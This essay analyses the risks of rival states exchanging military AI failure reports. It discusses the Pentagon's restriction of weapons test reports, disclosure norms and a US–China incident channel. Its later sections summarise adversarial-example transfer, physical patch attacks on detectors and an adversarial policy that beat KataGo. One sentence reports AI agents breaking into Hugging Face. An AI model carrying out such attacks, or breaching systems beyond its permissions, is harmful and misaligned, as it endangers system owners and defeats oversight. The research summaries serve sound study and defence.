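It is much harder to filter dangerous information out of a failure report than out of an arms inspection, because the weakness is what the report is about. Engineers fixing a classifier and attackers exploiting it may both need to know that it fails in fog. In an arms inspection, the dangerous information is usually a by-product, and negotiators can sometimes filter it out. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft may carry only agreed sensors with a fixed resolution, and the country below can inspect them before the flight.

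Sharing failure reports also exposes a state for longer than monitoring does. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can close itself to monitoring again, and its rival then loses the advantage that openness gave it. But if a state stops sending failure reports, its rival still has the old ones, which remain useful for as long as the flaws exist.

A state that sends failure reports, however, doesn't have to prove that it is obeying a treaty. It can send a vague report, or one that covers only one type of system, and the rival may still learn something. Unlike in the model, the exchange has no minimum level of openness below which it is worthless. But if the rival wanted proof that the sender wasn't hiding its worst failures, it would have to ask for logs or inspections, and the sender would face the same trade-off as in arms control.

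An exchange of reports would probably also bring smaller benefits than an arms control agreement. A successful agreement saves both states the cost of an arms race, while the reports might prevent a few accidents. A state therefore has less reason to accept the same exposure, unless one of those accidents would have started a war.

Bucknall and colleagues, who include researchers from universities and think tanks in several countries, consider the risks of working with rivals on AI safety more generally. They identify four:

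- the work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere
- it might help a rival catch up
- it might expose sensitive information about other important technology
- it might give a hostile participant an opportunity for sabotage, such as inserting a backdoor into shared software

The most direct risk of exchanging failure reports is that they would expose a military's weaknesses to its rival. The rival could also become more capable by learning how to fix its own weapons.

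Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of cooperation and find research on verification and the writing of shared protocols less difficult than building joint infrastructure or evaluating models together. They include standards for AI incidents among the protocols. Two governments could, for example, agree on what counts as an incident without telling each other about any. Such a standard would also have to specify who receives which information, and Bucknall and colleagues do not say who should receive what. They do think that data on non-public incidents may be crucial for monitoring and estimating risks. Their analysis covers technical research on AI safety, not weapons in particular, and they leave a detailed study of the benefits to others.

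### Reports that are harmless only on their own

Officials who approve reports one at a time may miss that facts harmless on their own can be sensitive when combined, a problem called aggregation. Suppose a state sends its rival three reports about a reconnaissance drone over two years. In the first, it explains that the drone's classifier missed vehicles when the sun was low until new software corrected the fault. The second is about a maintenance delay and mentions that drones at one northern base still have the old software. The third describes a near miss during that base's regular evening patrol. The rival now knows where and when its vehicles have a good chance of passing unseen.

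The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of reports. Ten reports make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and satellite photographs or budget documents would add more. Intelligence analysts could always search for connections by hand, but AI could make the search much less work. A report that was safe to release ten years ago might then become dangerous.

Officials who apply this argument without limits can use it to justify withholding everything, since almost any fact might reveal something when combined with others. Knowing which facts an adversary could combine, and what they would reveal together, helps test the argument in a particular case.

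### The removal of the Pentagon's testing reports

In July 2026 the Pentagon used the aggregation argument to restrict reports that it had published for 25 years. The reports came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which assesses whether weapons are ready for combat before mass production. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests.

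The annual reports described how well major weapons worked and what problems testers had found with their reliability and maintenance. The most recent, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), was published in March. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026), the office disclosed that month that tests of the Army's Dark Eagle missile had not produced enough data to show whether it would be effective in combat, and that nobody knew whether it could withstand a cyberattack. A rival could infer that the Army was unsure of its missile, but would not learn how to defeat it. A report that gave the conditions and causes of a failure might reveal that.

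On 30 July, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to the reports. The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check. The Pentagon said its defence partners could still use the reports.

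Press accounts of the decision give no example of anyone compiling a vulnerability profile from the reports. The fear is plausible, because 25 years of reports would show which problems kept returning and which weapons shared them. But without an example, it is hard to tell how much more an adversary could learn from combining the reports than from reading a single one.

The Pentagon may also have broken the law. One statute requires the testing office to give Congress an unclassified annual report with no restrictions on who may read it. If the office writes a classified or controlled version, it must submit an unrestricted one at the same time. Another statute requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, concluded that the removal appeared to violate these laws. Its defence policy director, Greg Williams, told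 Bloomberg that he could not see how the Pentagon could get around them without involving Congress.

On 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on their chambers' armed services committees, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and called on him to restore the reports immediately (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They asked what analysis had led to the decision and requested an answer by 26 August. In their view, publishing the reports helps ensure that the armed forces fix critical defects before the defects kill or injure service members.

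The restriction did not make the reports secret. POGO found that the office had removed the links, but many of the files were still on the same Pentagon website on 17 August, where anyone who knew an address or found one with a search engine could open them. POGO then published its own archive. Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, had already described the removal and the reports' contents on 5 August in *Пентагон убрал из открытого доступа отчеты об испытаниях оружия за 25 лет* (2026). A Russian who first heard of the reports from that article had at least 12 days to download many of them from the Pentagon's website.

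Even if the office had deleted every file at once, foreign intelligence services would already have had years to save copies. Removing the reports could make them harder to find, and withholding future editions could deny adversaries new information, but neither could undo the earlier publication. This is good evidence for the claim that a government cannot take back a disclosure.

### Earlier restrictions and the dispute since August

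The Pentagon had restricted the reports before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials briefly removed them from the website, saying they needed to limit circulation. They still gave printed copies to news organisations, so the public could learn what the reports contained.

In early 2022, the testing office released a public edition that left out performance details for 22 weapons programmes. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that the section on the Marine Corps' CH-53K helicopter did not describe how it had performed in tests. The details appeared in a "controlled unclassified" edition for defence officials and lawmakers. Warren objected to this too. A Pentagon spokesperson replied that the office had hidden nothing from Congress and published different editions to share data with wide audiences.

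That dispute was about who should see defects that the Pentagon did not consider secret enough to classify. Responsible Statecraft's *Defiant Pentagon hides poor testing results behind phony firewall* (2022) accused the department of trying to hide deficiencies. The Pentagon dropped the restricted edition after public criticism, according to a 2026 article in the same publication.

The testing reports disappeared from public view in 2026. That year, defence officials also blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years, as POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) noted in July. The public had relied mainly on the testing reports and another GAO document, a yearly assessment of major weapons programmes, for unclassified information about those programmes, according to The Straits Times.

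Later in August, Military Times reported that readers still needed an access card. Since then, no reply from the Pentagon has become public, and the reports are not known to have been returned to public access. Congress could address the matter in the final 2027 defence authorization bill, but it is unclear whether the bill will mention the reports. Democrats, the party of Warren and Norcross, will take control of both chambers in January, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, so they will then be in a stronger position to demand an answer.

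### How secrecy can leave defects unrepaired

The main objection to secrecy is that it can hide defects from people who could have them repaired. In 2022, Warren argued that full disclosure makes the armed forces more likely to correct safety problems before they deploy a weapon. Watchdog groups added that the Pentagon would be under less pressure to act quickly if the public could not see the problems. In an older case described by Military Times, Congress made the testing office responsible for live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the performance of the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier.

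Engineers who work for the Pentagon can get a card to access restricted information, but they may still not receive what they need. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Says Air Force Improved Cybersecurity at Critical Sites* describes an audit of five Air Force installations by the Pentagon's inspector general. Most of the people responsible for control systems had not heard about vulnerabilities they could have addressed. The public version of the audit leaves out the technical details, which protects the installations from outside attackers. MeriTalk attributes the unresolved problems to staff shortages and poor communication, and does not mention secrecy. Even so, the audit shows that an organisation can hide a weakness from its enemies and also fail to tell the people who should fix it.

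Critics also doubt that security was the only reason for removing the testing reports. Hegseth had already cut the testing office's authorized civilian staff from 126 to 30, and GAO warned in June 2026 that the office would struggle to oversee tests if the shortage continued. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times it was suspicious that officials weakened the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. This does not prove that the Pentagon wanted to hide failures, but a government can cite the danger from adversaries when it mainly wants to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders cannot easily check its reasons if the reports are secret.

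These objections support telling engineers, lawmakers and voters about defects, but they don't show that a government should tell a rival. If Washington sent Beijing a confidential report about a faulty drone, the American public would learn nothing from it, and the drone's manufacturer would need a separate warning.

However, a government cannot inform its own public without also informing its rivals. The House's draft defence bill would require annual reports on AI incidents, and the Pentagon would apparently have to post them online under the publication law that POGO cites. Congress would then have to decide how much detail the public needs.

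A private exchange would give the sender more control than publication, because the sender could choose one recipient, decide when to send each report, and demand reports of similar value in return. When the Pentagon published its testing reports, every government and armed group could read them, and none had to offer anything back. But a private report would go to the rival that the sender most expects to fight, and it would need more technical detail than the testing reports to be useful to engineers.

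Nobody has publicly shown that an adversary used the testing reports to plan an attack, so their removal is weak evidence that sharing failure reports would help an enemy attack. It is better evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to a proposed exchange. Officials who consider 25-year-old summaries too dangerous for the public would probably be reluctant to send China a detailed report on how a current weapon fails, even if China offered one of its own.

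## The view that rivals should share some of the content

A government that won't send a rival a detailed report can still tell it that a failure happened and that nobody intended it. Supporters of partial sharing would withhold the details the rival needs to reproduce the failure, or share them only once the flaw no longer matters.

A sender can remove details from a report, delay them, or both. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for their governments, should give to similar institutes abroad. Thurnherr would share definitions of an AI incident by default, but puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies in the most sensitive category, because a leak could help someone steal a model. A less detailed version of those reports might be safe to share.

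Thurnherr puts the results of tests on an unreleased model in the most sensitive category, but would let the institutes decide case by case after its release. The recipients are a network of institutes that does not include China, so a rival would presumably receive less.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

Software security has well-developed rules for revealing a weakness in stages. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker of the product first and the public later. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain message lets a stranger take over a home router. The usual steps are:

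1. The researcher sends the maker a private report that explains how to reproduce the attack.
2. The maker acknowledges the report and checks that the attack works.
3. The maker writes and tests a repair, and the researcher keeps quiet in the meantime.
4. The maker releases the repair with a public notice, which tells owners how serious the flaw is but little about how to exploit it.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details, ideally after most owners have installed the repair.

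If a maker does not answer, or a flaw affects products from many companies, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

CERT/CC's policy is to publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair exists. It may publish earlier or later in unusual circumstances, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or a repair would require changing a technical standard.

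Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If a maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. Otherwise it publishes when the 90 days are over, although it may allow 14 more if a fix is nearly ready. A maker gets only 7 days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

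For a flaw reported on 1 March, CERT/CC's deadline would be 15 April and Project Zero's would be 30 May. If the maker released a fix on 20 April, Project Zero would publish the details on 20 May.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that adds a much earlier announcement. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but leaves out the technical details. Other companies that build the faulty software into their own products can then prepare for the repair. Like an incident notification, the announcement reveals a problem but not its cause, though attackers also learn from it which product to examine.

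Some researchers would rather publish everything immediately, a practice called full disclosure. In its early years, CERT/CC generally waited for a fix before it said anything publicly, so software makers had little reason to hurry. Frustrated researchers started posting details on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. CERT/CC adopted its 45-day limit in 2000.

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, defended full disclosure in a 2007 essay. He argued that companies used to ignore private reports of flaws because a flaw the public didn't know about did not embarrass them. He accepted that telling the maker first is a good idea, but thought it works only because the researcher can threaten to publish. Supporters also say that attackers may already know about a flaw, and that users who know about it can protect themselves at once, for example by switching off the faulty feature.

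Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued the opposite in 2001. He said published attack instructions had helped people write worms such as Code Red, which spread from computer to computer that summer. He thought users needed to know how to protect themselves, and that a working attack did not help them do it.

Fixed deadlines are a compromise between these positions. The maker gets time to write a patch, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to finish.

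### When the first reader is the likely attacker

In coordinated disclosure, the maker of a router learns about a flaw first because it can repair the router. A rival state cannot repair the sender's drone and is the party most likely to attack it. A sender that copied this practice literally, with its rival in the maker's place, would give its rival the most dangerous details when they were most useful to an attacker.

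It makes more sense to treat the rival like the public. Operators who notice a fault in a drone would tell the developer, who would write a fix and give it to every force that uses the drone, including allies. If the fault had caused an incident that affected the rival, the sender would tell the rival about the incident straight away. The rival would get technical details last, if at all.

Even then, nobody could enforce a deadline for disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a router does not work for its maker and can publish without the maker's consent. An armed force that reports on its own drone acts as both researcher and maker, so it can keep extending its own deadline. Its rival cannot threaten to publish a flaw that it doesn't know about. The two governments could agree on a maximum delay, but a sender could always claim that its repair wasn't finished, and repairs to weapons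 may in fact take much longer than 90 days.

The software model fits better when both sides use the same product. If American and Chinese drones relied on the same open-source image-processing code, each country could repair its own copy, and a warning would help the recipient the way it helps a router maker.

There is some evidence that American officials would find this kind of cooperation easier. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked experts to rate twelve topics for a US–China dialogue on AI safety before the September 2026 summit. Seven of the experts were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. The sample is very small and comes from Kimmel's professional contacts. Kimmel also notes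 that the software work would require close cooperation.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which is the least revealing part of the middle course. After meeting China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

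Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea at a summit in Washington a few days later. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the results in similar terms but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

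Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the prepared text, which the Treasury released that day. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also expected them to set up a direct channel so either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

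The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted him as saying the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human control as topics, so that agenda may be mainly American. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out three days later that Bessent had not said whether the channel was already operating.

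### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the time of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. Trump gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

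The leaders therefore discussed AI in November as planned, but it is unclear whether their officials held the promised round of the dialogue. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for that round. Neither WGCU's account of the trip nor The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, which covers Bessent's interview, mentions such a session or reports that the incident channel has opened.

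If it did open, an official on duty would not know from the public statements which incidents to report, whom to call or what the other side should do with the message. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. He gave Voice of America the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

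Each government would also need to find out about incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would first need rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. A government without such rules could fail to report an incident because the company involved had not told it.

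The channel concerns advanced AI in general, and neither government has said it covers weapon failures. Bessent spoke of incidents involving each country's models. Triolo's example was an AI agent that gains access to foreign websites without permission. Something similar happened in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A drone's target classifier is also a model, but an official could reasonably conclude that the channel was not meant for it.

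The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement limits what commanders may let military AI do, but it does not require them to tell anyone when the AI fails.

Supporters see the channel's modest scope as an advantage. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said the two countries would not have to trust each other first, only to recognize that they share some vulnerabilities. He suggested naming contact points, classifying incidents, and agreeing on emergency procedures, none of which requires describing how any system fails. These measures are meant to let each side establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis.

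The governments might later share more. Chan thought cooperation could start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, although distrust might hinder this. Triolo expected an incident channel to remain useful in tense periods, but said its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### Two proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

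Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, have worked out some of the missing details. Their paper *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published after Trump and Xi's first meeting of the year, in May, provisionally recommends a voluntary channel between civilian agencies for sharing factual, technical information about incidents. Neither side would use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy.

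The U.S. State Department could run the channel with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with leading AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. This would put technical staff at both ends who could judge how serious a message was when it arrived.

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments often suspend military contacts during political disputes. The existing telephone link between the two defence ministries also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and Chinese officials have left some crisis calls unanswered. To keep the new channel working, the two sides would use it for routine exchanges as well as emergencies.

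They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes clearly hostile acts by a state, which the two governments would handle elsewhere, and slow problems such as a gradual loss of performance.

This is a sensible definition for a hotline, because officials would soon ignore one that rang for every software error. But it excludes much of what engineers learn from, because most near misses do not require a large-scale response. A fault like the one in the Patriot, which slowly worsened while the battery ran, would have fallen outside the definition at least until people died.

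The armed forces have a larger part in the institute's other proposal. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The forum would have four tasks:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
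- regularly sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting up procedures for incident notification
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group to oversee subgroups on military and non-military matters, with technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. They also propose adapting existing defence channels to cover military AI in the physical world, presumably including drones and uncrewed boats.

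The two proposals could work together. A civilian hotline could carry the first message after an incident, and a military subgroup could review the details weeks later, when both sides knew more. The review would put more pressure on the sender to reveal a cause. In the first message, a navy could say that it fired by mistake without explaining why. Officers at the review would ask why it happened and whether it could happen again, and any convincing answer would include part of a failure report.

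### A drone and a squid boat

An invented case shows how much of a report a sender could safely bring to such a review. A frigate uses a small drone with an infrared camera to watch nearby boats at night. The drone's software labels each boat harmless or threatening. At 02:10, a fishing boat from the rival country switches on a long row of lamps to attract squid. The software labels it an armed boat launching rockets, and the frigate fires warning shots. They miss the boat by 300 metres and nobody is hurt.

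Engineers later find that when a row of bright lights suddenly appeared in the night footage used to train the software, the lights were nearly always rockets, and none of the footage showed squid boats. They test the software on 400 clips of squid boats switching on their lamps, and it makes the same mistake in 112 of them, or 28 percent. The error happens only within 8 kilometres and lasts about 20 seconds. The navy orders crews to look at the camera picture before firing, and plans to have new software on every drone by September.

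The navy could describe the incident to its rival in three ways:

| | Full report | Redacted report | Bare notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Time, position, ship and drone model | A ship fired near a civilian boat at night | Time, position and a statement that the shots were a mistake |
| Conditions | Squid lamps switched on within 8 km; error lasts 20 seconds | Unusual lighting | None |
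| Cause | Training footage linked sudden rows of lights with rockets | Gaps in the training footage | An identification error |
| Remedy | Crews check the picture; new software by September | Crews check the picture | The ship has stopped firing |
| Test data | 400 clips with 112 errors | None | None |
| Safety lesson | Test the software on squid boats, and check the picture | Check the picture | Almost none |
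| Attack value | High until the repair is complete | Low, unless the rival can work out the conditions | Very low |

With the full report, the rival's engineers could film their own squid fleet and find out within days whether their software makes the same mistake. The rival's navy could use the same information to put lamps on an empty barge and trick the frigate into wasting ammunition. It could also send a real fishing crew with a camera, hoping to film the frigate shooting at civilians. It would know from the repair date how long it had to try either.

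The bare notification would help with neither. The rival's government would hear, perhaps within the hour, that the frigate's captain had not meant to attack its citizens. It would also learn that the frigate's equipment can misidentify a boat, but it could already suspect that from the shots. It would still have to decide whether to believe the message.

The rival's investigators can fill in the condition missing from the redacted report if they interview the fishermen, who know that they had just switched on their lamps when the shooting started. The notification makes this easier because it must include the exact time and place, or the rival could not match it to the event. Without the interviews, the redaction would seem to protect the sender fairly well, because "unusual lighting" could mean a low moon, a searchlight, a flare or many other things.

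Removing names would not help much either. De-identification protects a pilot who reports an incident to NASA because thousands of other pilots also send reports. When only two states exchange reports, each knows that the other sent the reports it receives, and it may know of only one incident that fits the description.

Redaction would conceal the cause better if the boat had come from the sender's own country and no foreigner had seen the shots. But the rival's engineers would then have trouble guessing what "unusual lighting" meant and would not know what to test. If the sender wrote "squid lamps" instead, the engineers would know what to test, but an attacker would also know how to cause the failure.

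The advice to check the camera picture can still be shared because, like the lesson about touchscreens from the USS John S. McCain, it is about how people use the machine. An attacker would learn only that the frigate's crew had trusted the label and that crews are now supposed to be more careful.

The navy could also share the technical lesson later, by telling its rival about the squid lamps once every drone had the new software. An attacker could do little with the information as long as the repair worked. But the rival's own drones might have the same flaw, and one of them could cause a shooting before September.

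The navy could also share a clue that is more specific than "unusual lighting" but less specific than "squid lamps", such as "lights that appear suddenly at night". The rival's engineers could run thousands of clips of such lights through their own software in an afternoon. But without a copy of the sender's drone, the rival's navy would have to try out different lights in front of an armed ship. A vague clue can therefore help engineers more than attackers, but this advantage shrinks if the rival has captured a drone or can rehearse on similar software of its own.

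## How much a failure report helps an attacker

To fool a drone, an attacker needs to know that it can fail, what makes it fail, and how to cause the failure reliably. A failure report can supply any of these. Its value to the attacker is how much it adds to what they could already do.

In the invented case of the frigate and the squid boat, a rival that heard about the mistake would learn only that the drone's software was worth studying. If it also learned that the lamps caused the mistake, it would no longer have to search for the cause, even without a copy of the software. With the distance and error rate as well, it would have a reliable way to trigger the mistake.

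Squid lamps are an unusually convenient trigger because anyone can describe them in a sentence. Many adversarial examples can't be described that way because they are patterns that a computer calculates from a model's inner workings. A rival without the model must calculate them on a different one.

### Why an attack can work on an unseen model

Suppose a classifier *f* gives a picture *x* its correct label *y*. An attacker tries to turn *x* into a picture *x′* that *f* mislabels (*f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*), without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε. With full access to *f*, the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and alter the pixels to increase the loss. Without access, the attacker does the same calculation on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hopes that the attack transfers, meaning that *f* makes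 the same mistake.

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) summarizes the early explanations of transfer, in which an input made to fool one model also fools another. In 2016, Liu and colleagues proposed that different models have similar boundaries between categories, so a picture that crosses one model's boundary has some chance of crossing another's. Also in 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow pointed out that transfer happens with simpler machine learning models too, such as decision trees.

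*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traced transfer to the training data. A model learns whatever details help it sort its training pictures, including brittle ones that people would ignore. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of trucks than of buses. Two models trained on separate collections of photographs could both learn to rely on that texture, and a change to it could fool them both.

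Two armed forces could therefore have models with similar weaknesses without sharing any data, if their drones photograph the same kinds of vehicle from the same angles. The overlap would probably be larger if both had started from the same public model, and smaller if only one used infrared cameras. So a description of the training data, or a set of test clips, could also help a rival build a better surrogate.

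Recent measurements of transfer vary widely. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods under the same conditions, using one surrogate to alter 1,000 pictures and testing them on other classifiers. An old method fooled the surrogate 99.6 percent of the time but fooled a classifier with a very different internal design only 7.5 percent of the time. The best method fooled that classifier 90.6 percent of the time. The old method fits its changes too closely to the surrogate, while many newer ones vary the picture or the surrogate during the calculation, so their success depends less on the quirks of a single model.

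*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the success of some transferred attacks varied significantly between target networks, and that complex networks were more vulnerable. An attacker who knows little about the target would therefore have trouble predicting whether an attack would work.

These methods improved without anyone reporting a failure. If a published attack already works 90.6 percent of the time, a report can add at most 9.4 percentage points to its success rate. But the comparison used digital files, in which the attacker controls every pixel. Someone who wants to fool a drone usually has to put an object in front of its camera.

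### Attacks outside the laboratory

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. Later tests on more cars were much less favorable to attackers.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from leading brands in the United States against published attacks that hide a sign from a car's software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate (the model used to design the attack), 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. Poor copying doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the team had reproduced three of the attacks on academic models with results close to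 or better than the published ones.

One likely cause is that once the car's software detects a stop sign, it keeps the result until the car has passed. An attack that hides the sign must therefore succeed every time the software could detect the sign. Suppose the software checks 20 times and each check is independent. An attack with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign on each check has only a 12 percent chance of hiding it on all 20. An attack that makes the software detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once, so even with a 5 percent chance on each check, it would work 64 percent of the time. If a drone's software kept detections in the same way, it would be hard to hide a real target from the drone and easier to trigger it with a false one.

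The two combinations that worked were completely reliable, although the original paper had reported a success rate below 20 percent for one such attack. An attacker could not have identified them without testing the cars, and would have had a 1 in 15 chance of picking a working one at random. A report that named a working combination would have raised that chance to near certainty. When most attacks fail in the field, confirmation that a particular one works helps an attacker a great deal.

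The rest of a system can also compensate for one component's mistake, but it does not always do so. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70 percent of the time but could still fail to affect the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route. It cites another experiment in which patches on the road made a car's automated steering take it out of its lane before a driver could react.

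Tests from the air are closer to the military problem. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, calculated patterns to hide cars from a detector, with full knowledge of how it worked. In digital pictures, the most effective arrangement was a set of strips around the car, which cut the detector's confidence by 85.5 percent. A patch on the roof cut it by 72.6 percent. Outdoors, with printed patterns and cameras 40 to 60 metres up, the roof patch usually did better. It reduced confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of normal on a street, and to between 21 and 75 percent in a car park. The strips left confidence at 43 percent in one test and 75 percent in another, probably because small errors in placement matter more when the pattern is on the ground. (The table of outdoor results cites a 2022 paper, so the measurements may not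 be new.)

The researchers also tried a random pattern on the roof. On digital pictures, it reduced the detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 56 percent to 20 percent, while the calculated patch reduced it to 6 percent. Covering part of a vehicle with almost anything may therefore achieve much of the calculated patch's effect, and an attacker doesn't need a failure report to try that.

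Other recent papers report stronger attacks. *R-PGA* (2026) computes a camouflage for whole vehicles that reduced average precision to about 7 percent, though only in a simulator. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its printed patches kept a high success rate in real scenes. These results make it unsafe to assume that an attack will fail outdoors. However, the patch result may not carry over to a reconnaissance drone, which would see a patch from much farther away than a self-driving car's camera does.

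An attack may stop working when the owner updates the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) notes that attacks may not transfer well between versions trained on different data. The report, which came out of a 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, also found that attacks on machine-learning systems had mostly occurred in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers using them.

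### A losing pattern in a superhuman Go program

Research on the board game Go gives the clearest example of a weakness that people can describe in words and then exploit. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each can capture a group of the other's stones by surrounding it. The best Go programs have been far stronger than human champions for years.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program to beat it. A Go program normally learns by playing against itself, but theirs played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It trained against weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones.

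The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule, the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played.

Another attacker, trained against the protected version of KataGo, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before the capture.

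This attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo, which examined about 4,096 positions before each move and was much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker otherwise played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that his team had fairly easily beaten later attackers of this kind too.

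The attacker did much worse against two other superhuman programs that it had not trained on, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's moves, but these programs played different ones.

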